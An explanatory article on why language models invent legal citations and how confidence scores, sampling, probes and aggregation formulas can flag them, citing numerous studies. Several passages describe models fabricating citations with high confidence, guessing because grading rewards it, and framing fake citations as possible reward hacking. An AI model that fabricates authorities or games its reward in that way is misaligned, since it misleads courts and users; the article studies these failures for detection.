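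For questions with one arbitrary answer, such as where a reporter printed a given case, the paper reaches a bound close to the earlier one. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound needs a lot of data to be informative, because one of its correction terms is (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

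The 2025 paper also discusses errors unrelated to rare facts. Some models are poor at a task. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the letters in a word, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted them reliably. Training data also contain falsehoods. Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata* names the invented cases to expose them, but a model trained on such opinions could still learn the names.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. As Kalai and colleagues note, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would not be a calibrated base model. But learning to recognize fabrications may require examples of them. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that a detector can't learn the task from correct examples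 alone but can learn it when experts also label errors. Post-training can provide such labels, which pretraining lacks.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of recalling a citation correctly would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining.

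*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining is better. If the chance is 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better. Answering and abstaining break even when the chance of being right equals t.

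OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Their scores per 100 questions depend heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty per wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
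|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

With no penalty, o4-mini scores higher than the more careful model despite making almost three times as many errors. With either penalty, even the more careful model scores lower than a model that never answers, because only 46% of its answers were right.

These figures also weaken the argument about incentives. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of these questions while most leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining, so how public benchmarks are graded does not determine what a developer trains. OpenAI says that evaluations push developers toward models that guess, not that they directly cause hallucinations, and the paper includes no experiment that measures the size of this effect.

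*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper attributes fabrication to both the inability to recall a fact and the reward for guessing, without separating the two empirically. The 2026 study compares obscure but real items with unanswerable ones, so that the model's ability to answer is about the same for both kinds but the honest response differs.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they count a response with one falsehood the same as a response with ten, which is too coarse for a brief with twenty citations. They also expect the incentive to guess to remain when a model can search, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

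According to Hu and colleagues, training a model to say "I don't know" can make it withhold facts it has learned, while training it only on correct answers pushes it to guess.

### What post-training does to confidence

Base models can have well-calibrated confidence in the meaning of their answers as well as in the wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on four question sets when they answered in a word or a sentence.

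Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, it could easily reduce its prediction loss by lowering the probability it gives its top answers. Pretraining should make that adjustment if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Written step-by-step reasoning makes that prediction harder. In their experiments, such reasoning broke the calibration of base models, and so did post-training by reinforcement learning.

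A right-or-wrong reward can make a model overconfident. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 60% likely and another 40% likely. Prediction loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers in those proportions, so repeated sampling yields a confidence of 60%. The right-or-wrong reward is highest when the model always gives the 60% answer. Ten samples would then all give the same answer, even though it is right only 60% of the time.

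The best-known example is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 plots, which both theory papers reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret this loss of calibration as a consequence of reducing hallucinations, although they note that the plots measure a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

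In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

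| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.37 on similar questions but worsened on the other question sets. In both cases, ECE matched the model's error rate, which was 37% on similar questions and 46% on the other sets. Together with an AUROC of 0.50, this suggests that the model gave nearly every answer full confidence. The improvement on similar questions is misleading because it came from the model making fewer mistakes there, while its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

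### Rewards that score confidence

To produce the last row of the table, Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A correct answer given with confidence 0.9 earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with confidence 0.9 but only −0.01 with confidence 0.1. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, at which point it is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability as its confidence.

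The logarithmic score lacks this property. If the reward used it, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.31. A wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0, so the model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

The new reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on similar questions and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Part of the benefit came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without that analysis, ECE was 0.09, still far below the 0.37 from ordinary training. ECE remained high on unfamiliar question sets, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

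This reward does not teach a model to abstain, because even a poor guess has a positive expected reward. A model trained this way could still write an invented citation and give it a low confidence score.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to directly train a model to abstain. They put a randomly chosen threshold into each prompt and applied the penalty that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. This failed in preliminary tests. The model refused about equally often whatever the threshold was, and too often even when guessing carried no penalty.

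They got better results when the model stated a confidence and software withheld any answer whose confidence was below the user's threshold. Averaging a rescaled version of the threshold reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 2qc − q², which is algebraically equal to Damani and colleagues' reward. In a third design, they took the score from the critic, a network that predicts the reward during training.

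Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On 100 very hard problems, the version trained with the Brier-type reward reached an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.786 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.706 for GPT-5. It was therefore better than GPT-5 at ranking its correct answers above its incorrect ones, although it solved only 39.5% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 68.0%.

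The skill carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the trained model's AUROC was 0.704, up from 0.561 before training but below GPT-5's 0.838. The researchers describe its calibration as comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.459. An error that large would make its scores useless as probabilities, though they have some value for ranking answers.

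*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a training method that doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number. The method samples several answers to each question, then rewards correct answers for agreeing with the rest and incorrect ones for disagreeing. If this worked for citations, a model would name the same case each time when the case was real and a different one each time when it was inventing them, so repeating the question would expose the fabrication.

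Neither Damani and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested their methods on law. Both methods need each training answer to be marked right or wrong. A database lookup could check whether a citation exists, but not whether a brief describes the case fairly. A model trained only on lookups could learn to assign low confidence to an invented case while remaining fully confident in a false account of a real one.

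## How is a confidence score obtained from a model?

Few people who need a confidence score can retrain a model to produce better ones, so the table lists the four main ways to get a score from a model that someone else trained. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. P(True) also uses token probability, but it has its own row because it requires asking the model a follow-up question.

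| Method | What it requires | Extra work for each citation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A chat window | One short question |
| Token probability | The probabilities recorded while the model wrote | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities for a follow-up question | One short question |
| Repeated sampling | The chance to ask again, if possible with the original prompt | About 3 to 10 more answers, and a way to compare them |
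| Probe | The model's activations, and labeled examples for training | Almost none after training |

### Stated confidence

A user can get a stated confidence from any chatbot by giving it the citation and asking for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the case exists. Software can do this for every citation in a brief and read the numbers from the replies. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 confidence methods and credits this one to Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023). According to *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026), Miao Xiong and colleagues found around the same time that such scores are often too high.

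More recent models share the bias. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study, publishing their plan before collecting the data, and tested 11 models. Five were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and got 79% right. All 11 are now more than a year old.

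The nine-point average combines errors in both directions. Most of the models were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. They were also overconfident when judging answers that someone else supplied, about half of them deliberately false. This task is the closest to checking a citation in a finished brief.

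The LifeEval test isolates the effect of difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction will fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Narrowing this range makes the question harder without changing its subject, and US government life tables give the actual probability for each prediction. When the prediction had to be within 1 year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

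Citations to obscure cases are hard items, so the hard-easy effect would inflate stated confidence most where fabrication is most likely. The models did give lower scores to harder questions, so the scores could still rank citations usefully, but using a fixed cutoff such as 0.8 would be riskier.

Bakman and colleagues chose a confidence cutoff on one set of questions so that it would catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share it caught on new questions. For Llama-3-8B's stated confidence on trivia questions, that share differed from the target by an average of 17 percentage points even when the cutoff came from other questions in the same trivia set, and by 28 points when it came from math problems. For GPT-4o-mini, the differences were 8 and 14 points.

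Stated confidence is also coarse. In LifeEval, 91% of the numbers from the non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. If a model gives 0.95 to 12 of the 20 citations in a brief, a reader can't use the score to decide which of the 12 to look up first. The reasoning models were also better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others, and their stated confidence correlated more strongly with the actual probability (0.94 against 0.48).

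Hedged wording is a poor substitute for a numerical confidence score. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version's wording was rated less decisive (0.46, compared with 0.80 for the original), even though its confidence, estimated from token probabilities, was slightly higher (0.79, compared with 0.74).

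When a model's stated confidence in a citation is wrong, the model has typically given a high score to a case that does not exist, as in *Mata*. A high score seems plausible when the citation looks real.

### Token probabilities

Software that records token probabilities while a model writes gets a score with no extra questions. The probability of a whole citation is the product

P(citation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

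where each p is the probability of a token given the prompt and everything before it. Access is the main obstacle. Michael and colleagues planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities but could not get usable ones from DeepSeek's models or o3. With GPT-4o and the Llama models, the two kinds of score had similar calibration errors, and stated confidence was often slightly better.

Suppose a model writes a citation of ten tokens. Eight of them, such as "F.", "3d" and the closing parenthesis, follow from the format and have a probability of 0.99 each. The two tokens of the page number have a probability of 0.30 each. The product of all ten probabilities is 0.08, which is low, but a correct citation could also have a low product if it had many tokens. Taking the tenth root corrects for length and gives 0.78, which seems fairly safe because the eight easy tokens dilute the two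 doubtful ones. Using the lowest single probability instead gives 0.30 and identifies the page number as the doubtful part.

A fabricated citation can score well because most of its tokens belong to the format, and the format is correct. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, describes invented academic references as correctly formatted, suited to their context and almost impossible to distinguish from real ones without an independent check. Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. After "Varghese v. China Southern", the word "Airlines" is highly probable whether or not the case exists.

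Repetition makes the problem worse. Michael and colleagues noticed that the token probabilities for a model's final answer were no longer a fair measure of confidence if its written reasoning had already named an answer. A brief that cites *Varghese* five times would probably have the same problem, because the model can copy the last four citations from the first, leaving only the first as a useful measure of its confidence.

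Correct citations can also get low scores. Braun and colleagues point out that a sequence's probability depends on its exact wording, and many wordings can express the same answer. "Airlines" and "Air Lines" split the probability between them. Different cases also split it. If ten real decisions support a sentence equally well, a model might give each a probability of 0.1. That low number would reflect the number of suitable authorities rather than uncertainty about any of them.

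Researchers often use token entropy instead, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) scored names, dates, citations and similar items by the highest entropy of any token in them. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUROC of 0.94 on short trivia answers but only 0.74 on long texts. The drop may be partly because a long text can continue in many acceptable ways, while a trivia question usually has one right answer.

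The prompt can also make confidence scores less reliable. When Bakman and colleagues added an instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation, many methods became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially those based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Methods that compare repeated answers were less affected. Lawyers often want a brief to sound confident, so a drafting prompt could easily contain such an instruction.

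### P(True)

P(True) avoids the problem of alternative wordings by asking about the answer as a whole. The software shows the model a question and its proposed answer, sometimes with other sampled answers, and asks whether the proposed answer is true. It then records the probability of the token "True". For a citation, the question could be whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, is a real decision. Unlike stated confidence, this score is a token probability that can take any value between 0 and 1, so ties are rare.

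Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, but it has done poorly with some recent reasoning models. Braun and colleagues tested it on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral, using four sets of questions on mathematics, trivia and expert knowledge. Its average AUROC was 0.567, barely above chance. Semantic entropy, a sampling method, reached 0.678. Treating longer responses as less reliable reached 0.686, because the models wrote more when they got a question wrong. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the length score fell to 0.524 and semantic entropy to 0.660. Some of a confidence method's score can therefore come from response length alone, which offers little evidence about a citation because citations are short and have a fixed format.

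Models also judge their own text less accurately when it is long. Obeso and colleagues had two Llama models write answers, then asked each model whether a given sentence in its own text contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long texts. Training the models for this task improved the results only slightly.

Cutoffs for P(True) also work poorly on questions unlike those used to choose them. In Bakman and colleagues' test with Llama-3-8B, a cutoff chosen on trivia questions missed its target by about 4 points on other trivia questions, but one chosen on math problems missed by 26.

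### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Repeated sampling needs enough randomness in the choice of tokens for the answers to differ. The simplest score is the one that Nakkiran and colleagues used, the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. Semantic entropy uses the shares of all the groups. The software treats each share as a probability p(c) and computes

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the groups c.

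Suppose someone asks a model five times for the citation of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Every answer begins with 925 F.3d, but the page numbers are 1339, 1127, 871, 1204 and 562. That makes five groups with a probability of 0.2 each, so the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, the maximum for five answers. If three answers had matched and the other two had different page numbers from those three and from each other, the entropy would be 0.95. If all five had matched, it would be 0.

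The entropy depends on which answers count as the same. Software that compared only the volume and reporter would put all five answers into one group and give an entropy of 0. For citations, a program can compare volume, reporter and page directly. For descriptions of a holding, a model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Obeso and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check whether each answer implied the other.

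High entropy is a good reason to look a case up, but it does not prove that the case is invented. A model could give five different page numbers for a real decision that appeared only once in its training data, because it can't reliably produce the right one.

Scoring a citation inside a draft takes more work. Obeso and colleagues cut each text off just before the item in question, had the model continue it ten times, and measured the semantic entropy of the continuations. A brief with twenty citations would need 200 continuations. If a model had to judge whether their meanings matched, it would compare 45 pairs for each citation, or 900 in all. Having several valid answers is again a problem, because the continuations might name ten different real cases that all support the sentence, which would raise the entropy. Asking about one particular case avoids this.

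### Direct and indirect questions

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested two kinds of question about particular references. They had each of six models suggest 1,000 titles of computer science books and articles, and marked a title as real if a web search for the exact title returned any result. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with at least 99 of the labels. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the older GPT-3 invented 73.6%.

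For the direct question, the researchers asked the model ten times whether the title existed and used the share of yes answers as the score. For the indirect question, they asked in three separate conversations who wrote the work, then had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. The idea came from police interviewing, where investigators question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw, because independent descriptions are less likely to match by accident than yes-or-no answers.

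With GPT-4, the best direct question and the indirect question performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.887 and 0.878. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Averaging the scores from both kinds of question gave the best results for every model, though neither kind was effective with the smallest Llama model.

Running all the questions on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74, or 7 cents per title. At that rate, checking a brief with twenty citations would have cost about $1.50 at 2023 prices, which is very little compared with the cost of a lawyer's time, although the researchers called their methods impractically expensive. Their stronger objection is that someone who only wants to detect false references can get higher accuracy from a publication index.

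### Errors that repeat in every sample

Some invented titles passed the test because the model's answers about them agreed. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as the authors. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the similar title led the model to the same wrong answer each time. The opposite error also occurred when a model named a real title but failed to produce its authors consistently, which made the title look invented.

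Samples agree when the model puts most of its probability on one answer, but that answer can be false. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, five samples will all contain it in 77% of trials (0.95⁵) and ten samples in 60%, so taking more samples helps only a little. Training with a right-or-wrong reward can concentrate probability this way, and so can repetition in the training data. For example, a model that has seen many discussions of *Mata* might return 925 F.3d 1339 for *Varghese* every time.

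Legal versions of the indirect question would therefore need to ask for details that are hard to guess from the citation. Asking which court decided *Varghese*, or in what year, would be useless if the citation already includes that information. Asking which judge wrote the opinion would be better, though a model might keep naming the same prominent judge of that court. The outcome of the plaintiff's claim is harder to guess consistently, but comparing the answers takes more judgment. None of these questions would catch a real case that a document misrepresents, because the model might describe the case correctly every time.

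Sampling has an advantage when someone needs a fixed cutoff. In Bakman and colleagues' test on trivia questions, semantic entropy, a sampling method, missed its target by no more than 8 points on average for either model, even when the cutoff came from math problems.

### How a probe works

Obeso and colleagues designed a probe that scores each token as the model writes it. The basic version is

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b).

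Here hᵢ is the list of activations for token i, taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight in w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. That number is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a fabricated item, so a high value corresponds to a low confidence score.

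A second version adds small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to the model's layers. It detects more fabrications, but the adapters change what the model writes. In a comparison judged by GPT-4.1, the adapted version of Llama-3.1-8B won 36% of the time against the original. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output raised the win rate to 53% and barely affected detection.

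A citation has several tokens, so the researchers gave each item the highest score of any token in it. If the tokens of "925 F.3d 1339" scored 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.91, the citation would score 0.91, whereas the average, 0.28, would look harmless. An error often affects only part of an item, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002".

Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely for longer items. If every token in a sound citation had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a 10-token citation would have a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 25-token citation would have a 22% chance.

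Training follows the same logic. The researchers combined two kinds of error:

loss = (1 − ω) × error on single tokens + ω × error on the highest score in each item.

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from every token at first. Later, it has to give a high score to at least one token in a fabricated item and a low score to every token in an item that isn't fabricated.

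### Where the labels come from

Training a probe requires examples of both sound and fabricated items. Obeso and colleagues started with prompts that draw out many specific facts, including 500 about landmark American court decisions. They had tried less famous cases, but the models often refused to answer, which yielded little usable training data. Relying on landmark cases makes the training data less like the problem courts face, because fabrication is more likely with obscure cases.

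The researchers then gave each finished text to Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Claude picked out names, dates, citations and similar items, searched for evidence and labeled each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two labels as fabrications. If the search couldn't find a real but obscure court order, the probe would therefore learn to treat sound citations as suspicious.

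Labeling cost about $0.70 per text, so the training set of about 22,000 long texts from five models would have cost roughly $15,000 to label. A legal publisher or a large firm could afford that, and the researchers have released their data for others to use.

The researchers checked the labels in two ways. First, a person who searched the web independently agreed with 84% of the labels on a sample of 50 items. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. Second, the researchers rewrote Wikipedia passages, planted 904 errors in them and ran the labeling process. It found 729 of the errors, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The process correctly labeled every planted error it selected for checking, so the errors it missed were ones it never selected.

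These error rates affect the test results as well as the training, because the test labels came from the same process. An AUROC against these labels measures how well the probe predicts the verdicts of Claude with web search, which are sometimes wrong.

### How well the probes worked

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column gives the share of fabricated items each method catches when its threshold is set to flag 10% of the sound items in long texts.

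| Method | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, long texts | Fabrications caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.84 | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.98 | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes did much better than the other methods on long texts, and the linear version adds almost no computation. But the better probe still missed more than a quarter of the fabrications while flagging one in ten sound items. On a second set of long texts, drawn equally from medical, legal, biographical and citation prompts, that probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and caught 78% of the fabrications. These figures combine all four subjects, so they don't show how well the probe works on law alone.

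Using the probe to stop a model from answering can also block correct answers. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B gave about 21 correct and 55 wrong answers per 100 questions and declined the rest. When the researchers made it abstain whenever a token scored above 0.5, it gave about 10 correct and 9 wrong answers, so it avoided most of the errors but lost more than half of the correct answers. The loss would be smaller in a legal setting, since a drafter can look up a flagged citation and keep it if it is real.

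The probes also worked on text from other models. When one model's probe was run on another model's output, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on the first model's own text. A probe can therefore score a finished document, but the probe's own model must process the whole text. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, which may contain correct facts that a smaller model never learned.

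Obeso and colleagues say their method targets false items more than false relations between real ones. Misrepresenting a real authority is a false relation. The labeling process sometimes caught such errors by marking a whole phrase, but the researchers did not design the probe to detect them.

### Do probes transfer to legal citations?

The closest test so far is *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study with questions on American federal case law, computer science and medicine. It used 4,587 citations written by the model Tülu-3-8B, slightly more than half of them fabricated. A probe trained on general true and false statements was very good at telling true from false in new statements of that type, with an AUROC of 0.947. On the citations, its AUROC was 0.434, no better than that of probes trained on randomly shuffled labels.

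A probe trained on some of the citations did far better, reaching an AUROC of 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. To check whether the probe had merely learned which questions were hard, the study also tested a score based on question difficulty. That score reached only 0.522, so difficulty does not explain the result. This supports Obeso and colleagues' finding that activations carry usable information about fabrication. But the result comes from one small, compressed model, because the study had no budget left for the 70-billion-parameter model in its plan. The AUROC also covers all three subjects together.

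Probes can be narrower still, working on only one part of a citation. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B write computer science references and trained a separate probe to detect invented or wrong details in each part: authors, title, year, publication venue and DOI (a permanent document number). The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own parts, but 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, which is close to chance.

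This seems to conflict with the finding by Obeso and colleagues that a single probe performed about equally well on people, dates and organizations. The training data probably explains the difference. Their probe was trained on all of these types at once, while Chen and colleagues' author probe was not trained on mislabeled years. Both results suggest that a legal probe would need training examples of invented party names, wrong volumes, wrong pages and wrong years. It could still miss a name mismatch, because the name and the number can each belong to a real case.

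Braun and colleagues tried to avoid using labels. Their method finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to words for doubt and certainty, measures how strongly the model's state points toward doubt after it finishes reasoning, and combines the result with token entropy. The average AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.688 for a method that used labels. Among responses of similar length, it was still 0.693. The method performed best in their comparison, but none of the test sets involved citations, and the score would miss many errors.

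### When methods disagree

Two methods of estimating confidence can give very different scores to the same text. Gani and colleagues compared how decisive a model's reasoning sounded with several estimates of its confidence, on question sets that included legal reasoning. The rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 when they estimated confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they used repeated sampling. They concluded that no single estimate fully captures a model's uncertainty. A vendor that advertises a "model confidence" score should say which method produces it.

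Disagreement between methods can also be useful, since combining methods that make different mistakes can reduce errors. Bakman and colleagues found that combining scores from several methods noticeably improved detection, and that a simple average could be very effective. For a citation, a drafter could combine the lowest token probability, which might expose a doubtful page number, with repeated questions about the case, which might expose an invented dispute.

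## How do scores for single citations become one score for a document?

A brief with twenty citations has twenty confidence scores, but a clerk choosing between filings needs one score per filing. How to compute that document score depends on what it should estimate. In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the scores of a document's n citations, each read as the probability that the citation is real.

| What the document score estimates | Formula |
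|---|---|
| Average share of citations that are real | (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n |
| Probability that nothing is fabricated | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ |
| Expected number of fabricated citations | (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ) |

All three formulas require calibrated scores. The product also requires independent errors, meaning that one fabrication in a brief doesn't change the probability of another. The same formulas work for statements if p is the probability that a statement is correct.

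A judge is likely to care most about the probability that nothing is fabricated, because one invented case is a serious problem even if the other nineteen citations are good. A drafter who wants to know how long the repairs will take needs the expected number of fabrications. The average share of fabricated citations suits texts in which a few errors do little harm.

Software can also use the minimum, the lowest score of any citation in the document. The minimum doesn't estimate any of the three quantities, but it sets an upper limit on the probability that every citation is real. That probability can't be higher than the probability that the most doubtful citation is real.

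### Splitting, scoring and combining

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to score long texts. Each method splits the text into sentences or claims (single facts that someone can check separately), scores each one, and combines the scores.

A brief might state that in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* the Eleventh Circuit paused a time limit because of a bankruptcy. That sentence contains at least three claims: the case exists, the Eleventh Circuit decided it, and the court ruled as described. Scoring each claim separately would show which are doubtful.

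The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. They used 500 prompts asking for biographies and 400 asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, a model wrote the text to be scored and ten more samples for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split the texts into claims, about 25 per text, and labeled each claim by comparing it with the relevant Wikipedia article.

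The splitting worked well. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original text and three that the software had missed. The labels are less certain, because when GPT-4o regraded a sample of claims, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of them.

The method that Bouchard and colleagues recommend gives a claim a high score if the other samples support it. The best method for each combination of model and question set had a claim-level AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. Scoring whole sentences was less effective, with AUROCs no higher than 0.72, because one sentence often mixes true and false claims. Using more than five extra samples improved results almost no further. A court could not use this method because it has neither the model that generated the text nor the prompt.

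The researchers scored each text by averaging its claim scores, then compared that average with the share of the text's claims that were correct. The best correlation for each model was between 0.60 and 0.74 on the biographies and between 0.37 and 0.62 on the science and geography texts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between texts that the score accounts for, so the best scores accounted for 36% to 55% on the biographies and 14% to 38% on the other texts.

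Comparing whole texts without splitting them was sometimes nearly as good. One such method, which measures how similar the samples are word by word, reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.67 on the biographies. But it doesn't show where the error is. Braun and colleagues make the same objection to giving a long answer a single score, since a mostly correct answer can contain one unreliable claim.

### Why averaging won

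The ordinary mean gave the best results overall. Replacing it with the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, beat the ordinary mean in only about a fifth of model-method combinations.

This ranking partly reflects how Bouchard and colleagues defined factuality. They graded each text by the share of its claims that were correct, which is what the mean estimates. The minimum uses only one of about 25 scores, so it can't distinguish a text with two errors from one with ten. It is also sensitive to a single wrongly low score for a true claim.

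Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies also had many errors. About 28% of their claims were false, or roughly seven in a text of 25 claims. Almost every text like that contains an error, so checking whether a text has any errors would hardly distinguish one from another. The check is much more useful for legal briefs if most contain no fabrications and a few contain one or two. In a brief with one invented case, most of the evidence may be in a single low score, which averaging dilutes.

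Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum may work better than the mean in high-risk uses, where flagging any unsupported claim matters more than estimating average factuality. Their correlations do not measure how well either formula identifies texts with at least one error, so they give no reason to prefer the mean for checking citations.

### Comparing two briefs

Suppose one brief has twenty citations, nineteen scored 0.98 and one scored 0.30, while a longer brief has 100 citations, all scored 0.98. The table compares both with a brief that has twenty citations, all scored 0.98.

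| Brief | Mean | Minimum | Product | Expected fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 citations at 0.98, one at 0.30 | 0.946 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 100 citations at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| 20 citations at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

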